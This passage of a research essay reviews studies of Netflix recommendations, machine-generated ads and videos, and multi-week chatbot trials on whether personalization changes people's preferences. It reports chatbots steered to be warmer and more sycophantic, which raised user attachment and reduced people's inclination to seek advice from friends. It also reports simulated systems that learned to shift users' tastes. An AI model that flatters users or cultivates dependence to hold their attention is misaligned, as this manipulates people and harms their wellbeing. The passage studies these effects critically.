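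| Simulated homepage | Engagement compared with the current system | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

The second row, the popular list, is the mass-market version, and the current system gets about 14% more engagement than it does. Matrix factorization, a much simpler method that Netflix used about ten years earlier, also describes people and titles by lists of numbers. It would provide two-thirds of that improvement, and a decade of further work added the remaining third.

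The model also roughly estimates how much recommendations influence people. Someone who receives a recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who does not. About 51% of that gap exists because Netflix picked people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 7% is the effect the recommendation would have on anybody, and 42% is the extra effect it has on the people Netflix picked. A simple comparison of people who did and did not see a recommendation would therefore make it look about twice as influential as it is.

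These results come from simulations by researchers whom Netflix employed or paid. They think the true losses would probably be larger, because viewers would come to trust a worse homepage less. They decline to say how much viewers benefit from the current homepage.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment on a much smaller change. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for some of the 8.56 million subscribers in the experiment and gave the others every improvement its engineers released. Those who got the improvements watched 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles and watched on 0.21% more days.

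The last figure is large compared with the average rate of progress. If ten years of progress since matrix factorization amount to a 4% gain, the average gain per two months was less than 0.07%. Either progress had sped up by 2025, or gains measured over two months can't simply be added together.

The extra viewing went mainly to moderately popular titles. The improved system recommended the top 5% of titles less, the least popular half about as often, and the titles in between more. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data available. A recommender can already match hits to viewers reliably, but it has too few reactions to obscure titles to learn who would like them. The titles in between have audiences that are large enough to matter but hard to find.

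It is less clear that people enjoyed themselves more. They finished more titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs up, but a slightly smaller share of their plays earned a thumbs up. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to play additional titles they liked a little less.

### Advertisements trained on everybody's clicks

Netflix's recommender can only choose among finished programmes. Meta has trained a text generator on users' reactions, but taken as a whole rather than individually. Its advertising software offers businesses alternative versions of the text they have written. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write versions that get more clicks.

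Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture, title and audience. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of these texts to train a reward model to predict which one had the higher click rate. They then had a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, write new texts and trained it to produce more like those the reward model scored highly. This training tended to make the texts too long, so they added a penalty for length.

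The test ran for ten weeks in 2024 and included 34,849 American advertisers. It compared the new model with one trained only to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with the new model got a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a range of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

Some of the gain may come from advertisers producing more versions of their advertisements, rather than from better writing. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and those with the new model created 18.5% more versions. Meta's software favours the versions that perform best, so having more to choose from could have improved results even if the average text was no better.

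The system does not tailor advertisements to individual readers. It uses Prego's method, with a generator added to write the text. It was trained in a single round, using only past advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the generated texts back into training, which would make the search continuous.

### How Kuaishou turns a predicted interest into a video

The advertising system at Kuaishou comes closer to personalized generation. It works in six steps, as Cheng and colleagues describe them.

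1. Encode. A model describes the content and the style of each existing video and converts each description into a short code.
2. Predict. The recommender reads a user's profile and history and predicts the codes of the video that person would want next. This takes about a tenth of a second.
3. Instruct. A language model turns the codes, together with facts about the advertised product, into instructions for each shot, in about 2.5 seconds.
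4. Produce. Three agents plan the pictures, the sound and the effects, and call on video generators and other tools to make them. (All three are the same language model with different prompts.) They can go back over the result up to twice, and the whole step takes about 180 seconds.
5. Serve. The system stores the video under its codes and shows it to people whose predicted codes match. If it has nothing suitable, it shows the nearest match and puts the missing video in a queue.
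6. Feed back. Clicks, likes and purchases become the reward for further training. Because these are rare and arrive late, the system adds the reactions that Kuaishou's ranking models predict.

To guard against Goodhart's law, the training also subtracts points if a video's quality or its fit with the predicted interest falls below a threshold. The thresholds depend on reward models, so this guard is only as reliable as those models.

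Cheng and colleagues' live tests compare three versions of the system by advertising revenue.

| System | Compared with the older recommender | Compared with the generative recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Generative recommender, existing videos only | +3.53% | – |
| The same, with separate codes for content and style | +4.46% | +0.90% |
| Full system, with generated videos | +5.46% | +1.87% |

The paper attributes the whole 1.87% to personalized video generation. But the system in the middle row gets 0.90% from better codes alone, without generating anything, which leaves about 0.96% for everything else. Generation accounts for only part of that remainder, because the full system also includes the new reward training for both the recommender and the video agents.

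It is even harder to tell how much of the 0.96% comes from fitting videos to people. Kuaishou could have gained something just by adding new, well-made advertisements and showing the best ones to everyone. A comparison with generated videos that ignored users' interests would have tested this, but Cheng and colleagues do not report one. They also give no margins of error and do not say how long the tests ran.

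Kuaishou's system takes 180 seconds to generate a video, which is still too slow to replace these shared videos with individual ones. Generating a day's worth of clips for someone who watches 200 a day would take ten hours. Making just one new video a day for each of Kuaishou's 400 million users would require more than 800,000 copies of the pipeline running around the clock. With a faster generator, fewer people would have to share each video, and a later version might produce larger gains. So far, the best commercial test of Karpathy's idea has added at most about 1% to advertising revenue, and nobody has published a similar test of entertainment made by the same system.

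### Tailored text inside Meta's delivery system

Tailoring an advertisement's text to a group of people is far cheaper than making a video. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a 2026 field test, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran such advertisements on Meta's platforms in Britain. They had three language models write texts promoting newspaper articles and picked the best texts for a single article. Four audiences could see the advertisements: women, men, people aged 18 to 24, and people aged 55 or over.

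The researchers compared three ways of tailoring. One changed the wording, for instance to informal language for young adults. Another added themes that were not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers. The third picked out details from the article that might appeal to the audience. The researchers also tested a text written for a general audience and a version with only the picture. The table gives the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved or commented on each version.

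| Audience | Picture only | Text for everybody | Tailored wording | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 or over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant effect overall, but tailored wording significantly reduced engagement among older adults. The picture alone did about as well as most of the texts.

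The test was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Each version reached about 500 to 800 people, so only a difference of at least six or seven points had a good chance of being detected. In all four audiences, the version with added themes did better than the text written for everybody, by 2.5 points on average. That would be a gain of about 12% if it were real, but this strategy was picked as the best of three after the results were seen, and chance could easily produce a gain of that size.

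The researchers also asked 800 people from the same four groups which version they preferred. Women, men and young adults most often chose the text written for everybody, although it had no advantage in the live test. Older adults thought tailored wording would appeal most to people like them, but in the live test it was the only version that clearly put them off. This is further reason to give less weight to studies that rely on people's judgements of whether a message would work.

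As in the Facebook personality campaigns, the live test was not truly randomized, because Meta's software determined who saw each advertisement. El Fraihi and colleagues studied this selection in another test, with no target audience set and only the text changed. Men made up 63% of the people reached with the picture alone and 54% with wording tailored to women. Text with details selected for young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%.

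Older adults made up 14% of the audience for the picture alone, but only 8% when the wording or themes were tailored to them, the opposite of the intended effect. The paper suggests that Meta's software did not associate the article with older people, and that the new text did not change this but made the article seem less relevant to the rest of the audience.

A tailored advertisement can do better on a platform without being more persuasive, if the tailoring helps the software find people who were already interested. The tailored versions did better on Meta's own measures in most groups, with a lower cost per like or comment. That matters to advertisers, but it isn't evidence that tailoring changes what people want.

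### Whether people want to watch generated video

A generator may be able to tailor videos to people and still lose to human creators if viewers like its videos less. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Local Life, a channel on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. About 30% of the channel's videos came from the platform's own AI tool.

A simple comparison of AI and human-made clips could mislead, because the platform chooses which videos to show people and people choose which to finish. The researchers therefore matched 47,288 viewings of AI clips from April and May 2025 with similar viewings of human-made clips. Viewers were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI clip past the platform's minimum time, and 2.7 points less likely to finish it. The typical difference in watch time was only about a fifth of a second.

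Creators who used the tool made up for this by posting more. Among 2,497 matched pairs, the creator who used the tool typically posted four more videos over the two months than the one who didn't, and got about as many views in total. The platform's recommender showed new AI clips less often than matched human ones, and less often still when more AI clips were posted or viewers liked them less. The average viewer's engagement with each clip hardly changed as the supply of AI clips grew.

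Shi and colleagues also found that a ranking system driven by each viewer's own feedback showed people a larger share of AI clips than one driven by feedback from the whole population. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that most viewers dislike AI clips but a minority enjoys them, and only a system that uses individual feedback can identify that minority.

The study's daily measure of how much viewers liked AI clips relative to human-made ones stayed low throughout the two months, with no sign that viewers were acquiring a taste for them. The tool dates from 2024, though, and newer generators are much better. Creators also made these clips for anyone who might watch, so the result concerns generated video in general, not video made for one person.

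OpenAI's Sora video app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Monthly downloads then fell quickly. The analytics company Appfigures counted 3.2 million in November 2025, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. International Business Times UK reports about 1.1 million for February.

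Downloads measure how many people try an app, and the figures for use are worse. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora grew to about a million users and soon fell to about half that, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* specifies that these were daily users. By the end of January, people had downloaded the app nearly 10 million times, so perhaps one download in twenty still led to use on a given day. (This is rough, since one person can download an app twice.)

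OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. Low demand was only part of the reason. Sora also cost about a million dollars a day, or roughly two dollars for each remaining daily user, and a cheaper app with half a million daily users might have survived. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes the closure as part of a turn towards business products at a time when computing power was scarce. According to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026), which summarizes a report by the American outlet The Information, OpenAI was negotiating in October to hand Sora over to a start-up that would sell it to film-makers as a professional tool.

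Sora's decline is evidence against the prediction that generated video would be ten times as addictive as TikTok as soon as it existed. It is much weaker evidence against Karpathy's view, because Sora did not work the way he proposed. Sora's users wrote the prompts, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained the generator to hold a particular viewer's attention.

### From engagement to preference

A randomized test like Netflix's can show that a change in the system caused people to watch more, but it cannot by itself show why. Viewing will rise if a recommender gets better at finding what people already like, but also if it gradually makes them like what it offers.

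Netflix's data illustrate how hard it is to tell whether content changes people's tastes or reveals tastes they already had. Zielnicki and colleagues' model updates its estimate of a person's tastes after everything they watch, so once someone has seen a film about sport, it predicts that they are more likely to pick a series about sport. The film may have given them a new interest, or they may have liked sport all along. Economists have methods for separating the two explanations, but the researchers say they were more interested in following how tastes develop. Both explanations are usually equally useful to a company that wants to predict a viewer's next choice.

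Averages can also change because the audience changes, as happened on the simulated news site that ended up with a single type of reader. Sora's remaining users may well have been more enthusiastic than its first million, but that would not show that the app made them more enthusiastic. Randomized tests mostly avoid this problem if researchers keep the people who leave in the analysis.

Advertising revenue is a less direct measure of preference than watch time. Like the make-up campaign's figures, Kuaishou's don't separate purchases of things people already wanted from purchases, if any, by people who came to want a kind of product they had never cared about.

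Small changes in engagement don't rule out larger changes in preference. In Netflix's experiment, total viewing rose by only 0.37%, while the range of titles people watched changed by about three times as much. A system could in principle greatly change what people like without increasing their viewing time. In the two-line model, the steering system reduced viewing time at first.

Companies could get much closer to an answer with tests they already run. Netflix's two groups were alike at the start, so a difference in their tastes after 60 days would have to come from the recommendations. But Aridor and colleagues measured choices while the two groups were still seeing different homepages. After the 60 days, Netflix could show a sample from both groups the same popular titles for a month and compare what they picked. Zielnicki and colleagues' estimate implies that this would reduce those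 people's engagement by about 12% during that month. A sample of 1% of the subscribers in the experiment would still include about 85,000 people.

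## Trials lasting days or weeks: repeated exposure against personalization

Several recent chatbot trials come closer than Netflix's experiments to measuring a preference shift. Participants talked to a chatbot for days or weeks, then reported whether they would miss it, whether they would look for AI companionship again, or whom they would turn to for advice. In two of the trials, researchers also randomly chose whose chatbot received personal information. Everyone in those comparisons used a chatbot repeatedly, which makes it possible to compare the changes that come with repeated use with those that personalization adds.

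### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel strongly drawn to a slot machine he hardly enjoys any more.

This helps in interpreting a rise in wanting. Suppose someone tries a generated video feed and soon wants more of it. If she enjoys it more than anything else she watches, it may simply suit tastes she already had. If she enjoys it less each week but wants it more, a good match with her old tastes is a poor explanation, and the feed has more likely changed what she wants. (A preference can also shift without any such separation. People who acquire a taste for opera come to like it and want it.)

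### Friendliness on a dial

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in people who talked to chatbots built to befriend their users. The researchers needed to control how friendly a chatbot was without changing much else about it.

Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which the model's layers transform one after another on the way to a reply. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was warm, with jokes, professed feelings or claims of personal experience, and the other was cool and businesslike. They used the pairs to train a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, and added it partway through the model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

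new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

A positive λ makes warm replies more likely, a negative λ makes cool ones more likely, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The vector doesn't depend on the user, so everyone at one setting gets the same dose of warmth, much as Moskowitz's tasters got sauces that differed in measured steps.

A prompt could also tell a chatbot to be friendly, but users can persuade the chatbot to ignore it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a test, prompted chatbots shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25. Raising λ also made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so the trial measured the effects of warmth and flattery together.

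The researchers enrolled 2,028 British adults, 1,996 of whom had at least one conversation. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or government policy, and gave half of them a chatbot with a memory. GPT-4o summarized that half's earlier conversations, including facts about the person, their preferences and their feelings, and the summaries went into the chatbot's prompt with an instruction to use them. For the other half, the chatbot started afresh each time. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a final survey about a month later.

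### Less enjoyment, more attachment

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cool ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued linearly, the difference would have disappeared about two weeks after the trial ended. The sceptics would expect this of a novelty. It also means that a company that trains chatbots on people's first impressions will overestimate how much they will enjoy a warm one later. People did not find the warm chatbots more helpful at any point in the trial.

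The measures of wanting showed the opposite pattern. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cool ones. They rose by 1.9 points a week across all settings, with slightly faster increases for warmer chatbots. At the end, people who had used warm chatbots rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers before the trial. Yet their sense that the chatbot understood them had declined over the month.

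Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and people liked the warmest chatbots less. (Baerends's gulls were similarly wary of the largest eggs.) Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28, so ordinary products were already fairly close to the peak.

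The rise in separation distress is weaker evidence that wanting grew than it first appears, because most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. It may reflect that farewell more than four weeks of deepening attachment. The late rise also affects the researchers' estimate that 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. They classified people by whether each trend went up or down, and a jump in the final week can turn a flat trend into a rising one. Warm chatbots raised the share of participants in this group by roughly 4 percentage points compared with cool ones.

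Kirk and colleagues also tested whether people would give up time for the chatbot. At the end, participants could leave immediately or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to it, and 44% stayed. Moderately warm chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the coldest chatbot also got many, and warm and cool chatbots did not differ significantly on average.

Among people who had only one session, the chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on their intentions a month later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure creates the demand. However, people in the four-week trial stated their intentions right after their last conversation, while the single-session group had gone a month without the chatbot. The effect of twenty conversations might also fade within a month. The results are good evidence that warmth changes what people say they want, but not that the change lasts.

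### What memory added

The table compares memory with the trial's other two treatments. Figures are differences on 100-point scales, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Warm chatbot instead of cool | Emotional topics instead of policy | Memory instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6* | No significant effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 | No significant effect |
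| Helpful | +0.2* | −4.3 | No significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

People noticed the memory. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, those who had a chatbot with memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 from the others. The margins of error for comparisons of this size are about 2 points, so the trial could have missed memory making the chatbot two or three points more engaging, but it would clearly have detected an effect as large as that of warmth.

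Memory did make people see the chatbot more as a friend, though only a fifth as much as warmth did. It also strengthened their impression that AI is conscious, by two-fifths as much as warmth did. People who see a chatbot as a friend may become more attached to it over a year, but there was little sign of this after four weeks. Warmth could also be mistaken for memory, since people whose chatbot remembered nothing rated it 13 points more personalized if it was warm than if it was cool.

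### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, focused their trial on personalization. They worked at Google DeepMind, part of a company that offers personalized chatbots. The 992 people in their analysis each had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship.

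The researchers compared three chatbots. The control had no personal information. The memory chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations, as in Kirk's trial. The survey chatbot received a description of the participant that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from their answers to a long questionnaire about personality, life events, habits and hobbies. All participants filled in the questionnaire beforehand, so answering it could not account for differences between the groups.

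People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day. In the control group, closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the last. The groups' average ratings were almost identical, at 4.16 for the control group, 4.18 for the memory group and 4.22 for the survey group. Given the reported errors, either kind of personalization could have raised closeness by as much as about 0.3 points, half the control group's rise over the five days, but the best estimate is close to zero.

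Participants also became more accepting of close relationships between people and chatbots. Their agreement that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot rose by 0.47 points, and their agreement that it is acceptable to seek care from one rose by 0.45. The largest rise, 0.74 points, was for sharing intimate information. Agreement that it is acceptable to seek advice from a chatbot rose by only 0.17 points on average, and less in the personalized groups. If the groups were about equal in size and began with similar views, it rose by roughly 0.29 points in the control group, 0.14 in the survey group and 0.07 in the memory group. The memory group also ended up less accepting of care from chatbots than the control group did. (The researchers did not correct these comparisons for the number of tests they ran, so one or two may be due to chance.)

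The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. After the first session, people with the memory chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the control chatbot, although it had nothing to remember yet. But it had the same instructions on how to personalize as the survey chatbot, which also did worse that day. The instructions may have made the advice less appealing, or people may dislike a chatbot that acts as if it knows them. The trial tested only one way of writing these instructions, and a company that optimized them might do better.

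The chatbot with memory had two other possible effects. The amount of personal information people revealed grew faster with it than with the control, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. In a task at the end, they accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions for using a household object, but no more of its impossible ones. The first result could matter for later personalization, because the chatbot would have more information about each person to use.

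Akbulut and colleagues also asked how comfortable people would be seeking advice from other people. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The difference from the control group was significant for experts and just short of significant for friends. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, than one that remembers earlier conversations. If so, the two kinds of personalization could have opposite effects on whom people turn to for advice, even if neither makes them feel closer to the chatbot. However, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it would need its own test.

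All the participants used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that AI caused the changes common to all three groups. Spending a week on relationship difficulties could make anyone less keen to ask friends for advice. The trial was also designed to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations or more. With a difference that large, the average person in one group would score higher than about 62% of the other group. Smaller effects, which could still matter to a company with a billion users, could easily have gone undetected.

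In a newer and much smaller trial, *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults discussed their stress with a chatbot every other day for four weeks. Both versions of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but one also had data that people could not easily have typed in: sleep, heart rate and activity, recorded by a ring they wore. In their comments, 44% of the people with rings praised the personalization, compared with 14% of the others. Stress fell by 14% in the ring group and 4% in the other group, but this difference was not significant. People had also, in effect, chosen their own group by answering one of two flyers, only one of which offered the chance to try a smart ring. As with memory in Kirk's trial, the clearest effect was that people noticed the personalization.

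### Shifts without a profile

Two other trials changed whom people want to confide in without varying personalization. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. Most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot 12 times, and the rest used no AI. Every chatbot was GPT-4o, with hidden instructions that made it agree with the user, stay neutral or challenge them. No chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

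Participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one, though they spent as much time with other people. The feeling that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

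The effect on advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, so it may reflect a quick judgement about a pleasant chatbot more than a gradual change in the person. The neutral chatbot was also unusually reserved, because a second step removed any remaining validation from its replies. An ordinary chatbot would probably have fallen between the two. Still, one hidden instruction, the same for every user, measurably affected whom people wanted to ask for advice.

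Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked about choices more directly. In a trial run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

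The researchers had randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points with personal topics and 9.5 with a free choice, but fell by 1.2 with impersonal ones. Spending time with a chatbot was evidently not enough to make people want to confide in one. Shi and colleagues measured stated choices without checking whom people actually confided in, and they ran the final survey at the end of the month of daily use.

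A shift like this can also happen after five minutes of conversation. In two laboratory experiments, the same researchers randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger for that long. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to the AI also changed the minds of some people who had originally asked for a human. Their opinion of how well an AI could support them rose to about the starting level of people who had originally chosen the AI.

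This suggests that people's tastes may not have changed. They may always have wanted a patient listener without knowing that a chatbot could be one. Learning this can redirect someone's choices for years, so it could count as a preference shift, but such shifts should mostly stop once people know what chatbots are like. A system that kept creating new wants would have further effects after a year.

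*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the longest comparable study of opinions. Once a week for four weeks, 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with one of four language models. Each person kept the same topic and model throughout. After every session, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of giving it to a relevant charity.

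Carrillo and colleagues published the conversations and ratings as a dataset, without analyzing whether opinions changed. The data could show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or fade, which single-session persuasion experiments can't. But the trial did not vary personalization and had no group without AI. The 770 participants were also the most persistent of the 2,644 people who registered, and were probably more interested in talking to an AI than most people.

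### One recipe for everyone, or a weak test of personalization

The simplest reading of these trials, which favours the sceptics, is that a warm chatbot is a mass-market superstimulus for companionship and that its memory of the user adds little. Warmth and flattery seem to work on most people, much as speckles work on most gulls, and a developer can find the most effective level by testing a few settings on a large group. People exposed to that level become more attached to AI and more inclined to seek it out, whether or not it has any information about them.

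The main difficulty with this reading is that even a chatbot without a memory responds to what each person says, so its users all receive different text, unlike the audience of a mass-market film. The trials show that remembering someone between conversations adds little, but they can't show how much of the effect depends on responding to the person during a conversation. To find out, researchers could compare the chatbot with something that offers sympathy to everyone but can't reply, such as an advice column or a warm radio host.

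Karpathy's side could also object that adding notes to a prompt is barely the kind of personalization he had in mind. In both trials, the chatbot was given facts about the person but not the goal of holding their attention, and nobody trained it on their reactions. The systems that learned to change users' tastes in simulations did so because training rewarded them for it. A chatbot that had learned over twenty conversations which replies brought a particular person back might have had a much larger effect than one that only remembered personal details.

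The trials were also short compared with the months Barnes had in mind. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total about 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes, and the five days of relationship advice took at most 1 hour 40 minutes. Some people spend that long with a companion app in a day.

There is little evidence yet that stronger personalization would have a much larger effect, though it is possible. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found only a small advantage from training on each person's own ratings, but the experiment took about an hour, so it could not show whether that advantage would grow over time. The training also increased flattery and friendliness, so training on individuals could change what people want mostly by strengthening traits that influence nearly everyone.

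Personalization might still matter for the dose. The peak at λ = 0.5 is an average across people who differed. From participants' answers before the trial, the researchers sorted 56% into a group of enthusiasts for humanlike AI and 44% into a group of sceptics. If enthusiasts respond most to a very warm chatbot and sceptics to a cool one, a system that set λ separately for each person could have a larger effect than any single setting, and it would need little other information about them. But if two settings captured most of the gain, a company could sell two chatbots, as Prego sold more than one sauce.
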